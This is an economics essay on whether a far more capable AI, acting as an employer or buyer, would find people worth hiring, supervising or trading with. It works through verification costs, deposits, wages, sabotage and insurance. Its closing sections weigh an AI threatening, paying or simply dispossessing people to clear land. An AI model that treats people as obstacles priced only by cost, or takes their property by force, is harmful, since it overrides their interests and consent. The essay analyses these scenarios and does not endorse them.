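Some mistakes stay hidden until long after the job is finished. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this delay at the center of their account of checking. In their model, the cost of checking a piece of work is

wage of the checker × time until the outcome is known ÷ experience of the checker

A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. This delay raises the cost of verification because somebody is responsible for any undetected error in the meantime. Experience lowers that cost because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting.

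Catalini and colleagues consider humans checking AI's work. They expect AI to make work ever cheaper, while human time limits how much of it anyone can verify. Most of that limit disappears if an AI does the checking, because it can examine more work by using more computing power and can share its experience among all its copies. Greater capability doesn't remove the delay before some results can be observed. Better predictions can reduce the doubt about whether a coat of paint will last ten years, but nobody can be sure until ten years have passed.

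But the wait would be just as long if a robot had applied the paint, so it puts people at a disadvantage only if the AI has more reason to doubt their work than a machine's.

Catalini and colleagues also identify a risk for people who hope to sell easily checked work. They argue that AI can take over any task that can be reduced to a measurement. A clear test of success lets an AI practice the task and count its own mistakes. So the jobs with the lowest handling costs may be the first that machines learn, at least when the work is done on a computer. Easy checking protects human workers best where a machine would learn the job slowly or need an expensive body to do it.

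### Could a cheaper AI do the supervising?

The most capable AI doesn't have to manage anyone. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) showed why organizations put their experts at the top and keep ordinary questions away from them. When it is hard to find out in advance who can solve a problem, it makes sense for production workers to learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists.

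Suppose an hour of the best AI's time is worth $9,000, so 20 seconds of dealing with a person costs $50. If a simpler AI that costs $4 an hour supervises the person instead, it can spend ten minutes on each job for 67 cents. If the supervisor passes one job in a hundred to the best AI, which spends 20 seconds on it, that adds an average of 50 cents per job. The average cost of handling a job falls from $50 to $1.17. This largely answers the objection that the best AI's time is too valuable to spend on people.

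Such an arrangement works only if somebody recognizes the exceptions. A worker won't ask for help if he doesn't know he has misunderstood the job, and a supervisor can't report a mistake she doesn't see. Luna's employee was late for months before anyone who thought it unusual heard about it. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the same problem as span of control, the number of workers one manager can oversee, and note that critical tasks may need closer and more expensive oversight than routine ones.

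If the $4-an-hour AI supervisor could do the task itself in an hour, it would cost $4, compared with $20 for the person's wage alone. Hiring the person therefore makes sense only if the supervisor can tell good work from bad without being able to produce it. Even then, the supervisor could generate its own attempts and test them, and $20 would pay for five hours of this. Human desk work survives only if the cheap AI would need more than five hours to find a good answer and the best AI's time costs more than the person's.

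*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a hierarchy like Garicano's and reaches a more optimistic result. In the model, a sufficiently advanced AI becomes the expert that people turn to for help, and some people who used to solve hard problems move into routine work. The least knowledgeable workers gain because they can now finish jobs that were too hard for them before.

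Suppose a person attempts ten jobs a week and can finish five alone, while an AI could finish nine of them. With the AI's help, the person also finishes nine. The AI answers five requests, each taking a tenth as long as a job, so helping takes half the time of one job. In that time, the AI would have finished 0.45 jobs on average. Subtracting this from nine leaves 8.55 jobs' worth of output to pay the person, compared with five from working alone.

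The model assumes that there is more work than people and AI agents can do between them, and it counts one AI agent as equal to one person with the same knowledge. If the AI does jobs nine times as fast but takes as long as before to answer a request, it gives up 4.05 finished jobs to help. That leaves 4.95 for the person, slightly less than the five from working alone. If answering also became nine times as fast, the person could still earn 8.55. So even in this optimistic model, human workers need the AI to get faster at helping them as well as at its own work.

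Ide and Talamàs also consider an AI that can advise but can't carry out the work, because of technical limits or regulation. Such an AI tends to help the least knowledgeable people most, since it doesn't compete with them for jobs. Total output is lower than with an AI that can do both.

### Work the supervisor cannot do

Physical work is the main case in which the supervisor can't take over. A cheap AI may know how to replace a pump and be able to check the result through a phone camera, but it can't turn the wrench. As in Luna's shop, its time is cheap enough that supervising someone can still be worthwhile. Ide and Talamàs put caregiving and construction in this group and treat their automation by AI-powered robots as a future possibility.

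Robots may take over such work one task at a time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a stage of motor production in which one operator ran a circuit-board dipping machine, soldered the motor cables and inspected the finished motors. Soldering took 163 seconds of a cycle of about 319. A robot now does the soldering. The operator still loads and unloads materials, gets machines running again after a fault, and inspects the motors, while the dipping and soldering continue in parallel.

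The job therefore still exists but takes half as much working time. The remaining work, including the checking, was the hardest to hand to this robot. How long that work remains depends on the price of better robots, and cheaper supervision doesn't affect it.

### One human step in a hundred

Some losses from error don't depend on the AI's time. Suppose a product worth $1,000 goes through 100 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. If machines do every step correctly 99.99 percent of the time, 99.0 percent of the products come out right. If a person who is right 97 percent of the time does one of the steps instead, the figure falls to 96.0 percent. The loss is about 3 percent of the output's value, or $29.60 per product. It is the same whatever the person's wage, so a machine that did the step for $20 would be cheaper overall than an unpaid volunteer.

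The loss grows with the value of the product the person works on, and is $29,600 on a $1 million product. It also grows as the machines become more reliable. If each of the other 99 steps succeeded only 99 percent of the time, and a machine doing the last step were no better, most products would fail anyway, and using the person would cost only $7.40 on a $1,000 product. Better machines make the same human mistake more expensive because it is more likely to spoil a product that would otherwise have worked.

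Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Michael Kremer introduced the idea in 1993. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economics writer aleximas gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

Not all work is like this, and where it is, an employer can limit the damage. If a check catches nine out of ten of the person's mistakes before the next step, and a machine then redoes the work, the loss falls from $29.60 to about $3. The AI can also give people work that is easy to undo. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an email, which needs strict safeguards when it is sent but not when it is drafted. The error chain is therefore most damaging for work that is hard both to check and to reverse.

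The 97 percent can also rise. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Suppose our worker rechecks the step and catches 63 percent of the mistakes, the rate in Panko's spreadsheet experiment. Fixing them saves about $19 per product, enough to pay for more than half an hour of work at $30 an hour.

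Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when automation is only partial, because the high stakes that make a careless worker too expensive to employ also make a careful one valuable. But this requires that some step remain that machines can't do well. Once a machine can do that step correctly 99.99 percent of the time at a low price, even a very careful person has little to offer.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a failure would be serious, the cost of monitoring an AI worker could make a human the cheaper choice. This makes sense while employers understand people's mistakes better than machines', but it is less convincing if the employer is an AI that can inspect other AIs more easily than it can inspect a person.

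### The cost of breaking a chain

Even a person who is better than the AI at a step may lose that step to the AI because of where it falls in the process. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model jobs as sequences of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or give it to an AI and check the result, repeating this until the AI succeeds. The worker can also let the AI do several steps in a row and check only the last one.

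One of their examples has three steps, with costs measured in units of the worker's time.

| Step | Doing it by hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the worker should do the first two by hand and give the last to the AI, for a total of 35.4 units. Getting the middle step right with the AI would take an average of 11.7 units of checking, compared with 6 units to do it by hand. But if the AI attempts all three steps together, the worker spends 4 units checking each attempt, and about one attempt in four succeeds, so the total falls to 15.6 units. The AI then does the middle step even though it is much worse at it than the worker, because stopping for the worker to do it would take more work than the extra failures.

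Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in how people use AI. The steps AI does tend to be adjacent, and AI is more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it also does the neighboring ones. Some of this evidence relies on a language model to order each occupation's tasks, but the pattern also appears in business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence.

In this model humans check AI, so applying it to an AI employer means reversing the roles. A person who does one step in the middle of an AI's work interrupts it twice, once for the handoff to the person and once for the handoff back. As machines take over the surrounding steps, an isolated human step becomes harder to justify, even if the person does it well.

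The reversed model also suggests that when an AI needs to hire people, it should check their work less often if its own time is worth much more than theirs. Suppose a job has ten human steps, each with a 97 percent chance of success, and a check takes 10 seconds of AI time, whether it covers one step or the whole job. Checking every step, and repeating those that fail, takes an average of 103 seconds. If the AI checks only at the end, 74 percent of attempts succeed, and checking takes an average of 13.6 seconds, including repeat attempts. More of the work has to be repeated, so at $2 a step the average wage bill rises from $20.60 to about $27, but the AI saves 89 seconds, which are worth more than $220 at $9,000 an hour.

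This assumes that checking the finished work once is enough to catch a mistake made at any step. When it is enough, the AI should give people whole jobs instead of scattered steps, and pay them for some failed attempts.

### How well do people and AI work together?

Experiments on teams of humans and AI show whether a person improves an AI's work, leaving aside the person's wages. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

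*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the team outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The second case would nearly always apply to a far more capable AI.

The same researchers now run an automated review that updates itself as new experiments appear. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone, so newer AI has not removed the problem. However, only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers with only small human audits. Peer review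 takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that are already out of date.

In many experiments of this kind, a person sees the AI's suggestion and then makes the final decision, sometimes overruling the AI when it was right. An AI employer could prevent people from making its work worse by keeping the final decision for itself and ignoring their poor contributions. It would still have to check the contributions to recognize which ones were poor.

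Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea of giving people whole blocks of work, though the comparison is exploratory and the experiments differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), which reanalyzes the 2024 data, suggests that teams may also improve when people learn how their decisions turned out and the AI explains its advice. An AI could provide both with little effort, but people would need time to learn from them.

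The gap between the team and the AI can shrink without human time losing value. Ide and Talamàs (2024) show why in *The Turing Valley*, using a model in which nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a problem. The AI tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to people, who spend the same time on each whether or not they solve it.

Suppose an AI solves 60 out of 100 problems, and people can solve 10 of the remaining 40. The AI then improves and solves 84, and people can solve 6 of the remaining 16. Human work now adds 6 solutions per hundred problems instead of 10, but people's success rate rises from 25% to 37.5% because the AI now solves many of the problems they would have failed to solve. If there are enough new problems to keep everyone busy, an hour of human work produces more than it did before.

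The improvement helps people in this example because the AI mostly learned to solve problems that they couldn't. If it had instead learned to solve the 10 that people could, they would have had nothing to sell, because they couldn't solve any of the 30 that remained.

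## Could an AI trade with people without supervising them?

Hiring people takes effort because someone has to direct them and check what they do, but a lot of trade involves neither. A shopkeeper who buys eggs doesn't supervise the farmer, and a company that buys a field doesn't direct the seller. An AI could pay only for results, hold deposits so that it rarely has to check, buy things that people already own, or pay people to stay out of its way.

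### Paying only for results

An employer that pays by the hour loses money when the work fails. If it pays on delivery, or pays a piece rate (a fixed sum for each finished item), the worker bears that loss. Suppose someone wants $15 per attempt at a job and succeeds three times in four. The AI can pay $15 for every attempt or $20 for every success, and a finished job costs $20 on average either way. But someone who also wants $15 per attempt and succeeds only half the time needs $30 per success, and so should turn down the $20 offer. Paying per success therefore saves the AI from having to find out who is reliable, at least if people judge their own abilities correctly.

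A public reward can save even more of the AI's time. To find a leak in a long pipeline, the AI could offer $200 to the first person who photographs the leak. It writes one notice and hears only from people who think they have found something. If ten people search and each wants $20 for the effort, the reward has to be about $200, so the AI pays for ten searches to find one leak. This can still be worthwhile when the AI's time is valuable.

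The AI must be able to judge the result, though, and judging takes time even when the AI pays nothing for the work. If an hour of AI time is worth $9,000 and a check takes ten seconds, each submission costs $25 to check. If three out of four submissions are bad, checking costs the AI $100 for each good one. Workers also tend to neglect whatever the employer doesn't count, as happened with complex work in the Indian garment factory.

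### Deposits and rare inspections

An AI can check less often if workers have something to lose. Suppose a worker saves $10 of effort by doing a job badly, and forfeits a $100 deposit if the AI catches him. If the AI inspects one job in ten at random, shirking costs him $10 on average, the same amount it saves him. A slightly larger deposit would make doing the job well the better choice. If each check costs $25, the AI spends an average of $2.50 per job on inspection, instead of the $25 it would spend checking every job. With a $1,000 deposit, it could inspect one job in a hundred and spend 25 cents per job.

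The idea comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) weighed the harm from offenses against the cost of catching and punishing offenders. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. If offenders care only about the average penalty, society can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing each more heavily, almost without limit. This stops being true if offenders like risk, because a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 may then deter them less than a 10 percent chance of losing $100. Becker cited evidence that people who commit serious crimes respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

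Employers seldom follow this strategy. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, noted that American companies rarely ask new workers for a deposit but spend heavily on monitoring. In 1983, about 7 percent of private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Companies typically checked every expense claim instead of checking a few and punishing cheats severely.

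Lack of money can't fully explain this, because an employer could still take whatever deposit a worker could afford. An employer who holds a deposit also has a reason to invent an offense and keep the money. Sending forfeited deposits to charity doesn't help much, since the employer can still threaten to give the money away unless the worker accepts worse conditions. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this temptation stops most employers from asking for deposits. They think legal limits on penalties and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale are likelier reasons. An AI employer would presumably face both, and its workers might also doubt that they would get their money back. That worry would be reasonable on a site like RentAHuman, where some requesters may have taken work without paying for it.

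Deposits also don't prevent honest misunderstandings, which caused most of the German bank's trouble with its Indian programmers, and they make careful people more expensive to hire. If a worker makes honest mistakes in 5 percent of jobs, and the AI inspects one job in ten and keeps $100 whenever it finds a mistake, he loses 50 cents per job on average and will want that added to his pay.

### Wages high enough that losing the job hurts

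A worker with no savings can still lose his job. But if he can walk into an identical one the next day, dismissal is no punishment. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, model an employer who pays enough to make the job worth protecting. Leaving out interest, and assuming that people have no income while out of work, the lowest daily wage that prevents shirking is

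e + e(a + b)/q

Here e is the worker's disutility from a day's effort, and q is the chance per day that the employer catches a shirker. Also per day, a is the chance that an unemployed person finds work, and b is the chance that a job ends for a reason unrelated to shirking.

Suppose a day's effort costs the worker $10, a is 1 percent and b is 0.2 percent. If each inspection costs $25 and always reveals shirking, the AI's daily costs are as follows.

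| Share of days inspected | Wage needed | Cost of inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $10.60 | $5.00 | $15.60 |
| 1 in 10 | $11.20 | $2.50 | $13.70 |
| 1 in 100 | $22.00 | $0.25 | $22.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $130.00 | $0.03 | $130.03 |

The AI can therefore check work much less often than every day, but without deposits it can't cut inspections almost to nothing, because the wage it has to pay rises too fast. It also has to offer lasting work. If jobs ended after ten days on average, the wage needed when inspecting one day in ten would rise from $11.20 to $21. Someone hired for a single afternoon has no future wages to lose, so this method helps little with one-off tasks.

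When every employer raises wages, no job pays better than the others, but employers hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment makes dismissal painful. In a world with little work for humans, the remaining workers might therefore be easier to discipline, unless people could live comfortably without a job. In the model, each extra dollar a person receives per day while out of work adds a dollar to the daily wage an employer has to pay.

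### When the damage exceeds anything a worker can lose

Penalties deter a person only up to the amount he has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because he can't pay more. Suppose skipping a safety step saves a worker $10 and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that costs $10 million. The step prevents $1,000 of damage on average. But if he has only $30,000 to lose, skipping it costs him $3 on average, so he skips it even if the AI is certain to find out who was responsible. A high wage has the same weakness, since the most he can lose is the value of his job.

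Dickens and colleagues describe the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where workers often slept in the control room. The plant was expected to stay closed for more than 20 months, and its owners were paying about $14 million a month for replacement power, or roughly $280 million in total. No control room worker could have put up a deposit that large. For work like this, an AI would have to watch people closely or do without them.

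### Buying things instead of work

If an AI buys a ton of copper, it can test the metal's purity without knowing whether the miners came to work on time. The seller has already supervised the miners, and the price includes the cost of doing so. An AI buying land or an existing building has even less need to monitor people, because nobody has to do any new work.

Suppose a piece of land is worth $1 million to an AI as a site for solar panels, and the owner would accept $600,000. The AI has to survey the land, confirm that the seller owns it and agree on a price. If that takes an hour of its time, worth $9,000, the two sides still gain $391,000 between them.

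The AI's speed threatens this kind of trade much less. As the AI gets faster, hiring people saves it less time, but its speed doesn't make a field any less useful. The field may become more valuable if AI systems need more space and energy.

An AI could also rent what people already have, such as a warehouse, a connection to the power grid or a cellar full of unscanned weather records. A lease gives the owner a continuing income rather than a single payment. But the AI then has to check occasionally that the property is still in good condition, for example that the warehouse roof doesn't leak.

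Defects can be hard to find by inspection. The owner of a field may know that a factory once buried chemicals there and say nothing. Buying newly made goods also only partly avoids the objection to human labor. The buyer of a handmade chair doesn't have to supervise the carpenter, but if a machine makes an equally good chair for less than the carpenter's wages, the carpenter can sell only to people who want a chair made by a person.

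### Paying people to keep out of the way

Grace points out that even a creature with no useful skills can sometimes add value by moving elsewhere. In her example, ants that leave a house for a plate of honey need almost no instruction, and the homeowner only has to check whether they have gone. An AI might similarly pay people to leave a valley it wanted to flood, or to stop flying drones near its antennas.

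Readers of her post argued about whether the homeowner should pay at all. One said he would gladly give the ants something that cost less than poison if they would leave for good. Another replied that if the ants believed the threat of poison, the homeowner wouldn't have to buy any. The first reader then said he would consider an offer in which the ants pointed out that killing them would cost $20 and asked for $1 to leave.

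A third reader thought most people would reject the offer as extortion. This reader compared it to people moving into a country without permission and offering to leave for $1,000 because killing them would cost $20,000. But the same reader could imagine people paying ants to leave an empty lot where the ants had lived for years. The difference seems to be who was there first, and people were there first in most places an AI might want.

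A threat is free only if every colony believes it. If poisoning a colony costs $20 and more than one colony in twenty ignores the threat, carrying it out costs more on average than paying each colony $1. Paying can also fail because, as another reader noted, ants are hard to find and might take the money and keep eating. If 2 percent of the paid colonies stay and need poisoning, paying costs an average of $1.40 per colony, so on cost alone the threat is better unless more than 7 percent of colonies ignore it.

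The homeowner can improve the deal by paying the ants a little each month for as long as they stay away. The US government similarly pays farmers a yearly rent to leave some of their land unfarmed. However, regular payments can attract new claimants, including some who threaten to move in unless they are paid, as in one commenter's joke about an ant mafia. An AI would probably limit payments to people with an existing claim to the place, since otherwise it would be paying people to become a nuisance.

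### What if one person in a hundred is a saboteur?

A less discussed objection in those comments is that a small share of saboteurs could make people not worth trading with. One reader guessed that 0.1 to 20 percent of humans, depending on the population, would respond to an order to leave by trying to hurt whoever gave it. The same reader wouldn't trade even with talking ants if 1 percent of them might take offense and spend their lives chewing through electrical wires.

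Whether saboteurs make trade unprofitable depends on how much harm each can do. Suppose an AI hires 1,000 people and gains $50 from each honest one. If 1 percent are saboteurs, the 990 honest workers bring in $49,500, so the AI breaks even when each of the ten saboteurs does $4,950 of damage, or 99 times the gain from one honest worker. That multiple rises to 999 if 0.1 percent are saboteurs and falls to 4 if 20 percent are. A saboteur who can only send in a false photograph does little damage, but one who can burn down a $10 million data center can wipe out the gains from 200,000 honest workers.

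Employers already tolerate rates of dishonesty far above 1 percent. Dickens and colleagues cite research from the early 1980s in which about 30 percent of retail employees misused their discounts or stole goods, and 27 percent of hospital employees took supplies at least once a year. Shops and hospitals kept hiring because each theft was usually small. In a survey of 113 retailers, missing stock came to 1.8 percent of sales, and employees took 42 percent of that stock, or about 0.8 percent of sales.

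This is only partly reassuring, because a thief, unlike a saboteur, usually wants the shop to stay open. Rasmusen (1992) also notes that if an employer can't prevent theft, a worker may be unemployable even at a wage of zero. The same would apply to sabotage.

The AI could screen applicants as a precaution. Dickens and colleagues report that some industries widely used background checks, psychological tests and lie detectors. Suppose a $5 test rejects nine of the ten saboteurs in the example but also 10 percent of the honest applicants. The AI is left with 891 honest workers and one saboteur. After paying for the tests, it gains $39,550 before any damage, so it can tolerate almost $40,000 of damage per saboteur instead of $4,950. But there may be no such test for people who have never done anything wrong and are only waiting for an opportunity. The reader who worried about chewed wires thought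 the most diligent, compliant or fearful 1 percent of people might make good trading partners.

An employer can also limit how much damage each person is able to do. A bank, for example, gives a teller a drawer of cash but not the key to the vault. If the AI in the example arranged the work so that nobody could do more than $2,000 of damage, it would still gain $29,500 without any screening. This precaution doesn't require judging anyone's character, but it rules out jobs that require access to something valuable, such as repairing the data center.

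Insurance is a third way to handle the risk. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, notes that people and companies often have to show they have enough assets or insurance before they can drive, carry hazardous waste or run a bank. Many wouldn't buy enough insurance by choice. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

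An AI that required people to carry insurance could leave much of the checking to the insurer, but only if the insurer can see what people do. Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make people take more care when insurers can observe their precautions and less when they can't. The requirement may also exclude people with few assets. Insurance spreads losses from sabotage but doesn't eliminate them, so the premiums would still have to be smaller than the gains from trade.

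Another problem with the sabotage argument is that refusing to trade doesn't prevent sabotage. Someone who hates the AI for taking over a valley can cut its cables whether or not it has offered anyone a job. Trade makes extra sabotage possible, mainly by giving people access they wouldn't otherwise have, and only that extra sabotage counts against trade. The saboteurs in the reader's example were reacting to an order to leave, so the example is a better argument against threats than against fair offers. Paying people might even reduce sabotage, since they would have an income to lose.

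### What people could still sell

If human labor becomes worth very little, better contracts won't restore its value. Deposits, piece rates and high wages can reduce the cost of checking a worker, but they don't make it worth paying a person $20 for a job a machine does for $5. Land, minerals, existing buildings and unique records could keep their value, because it doesn't depend on how well people work. An AI could also keep paying people not to interfere with it, though if it cared only about cost, it would pay no more than the cost of its cheapest other way of dealing with the interference.

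These trades would benefit people very unevenly. Someone who owns a copper mine would have a lot to sell, but a renter who lives on wages might have nothing to sell except a promise not to interfere.

Trades that need little or no supervision also depend on people owning something that the AI wants and doesn't simply take. Grace observes that we could get almost none of the ants' useful work by force, since we could only kill them and take their dirt and a few tiny mouthfuls of food. Getting skilled work from people also requires some cooperation, but taking their land doesn't. The trades that need the least supervision are therefore often for things that an AI could take without anyone's help.
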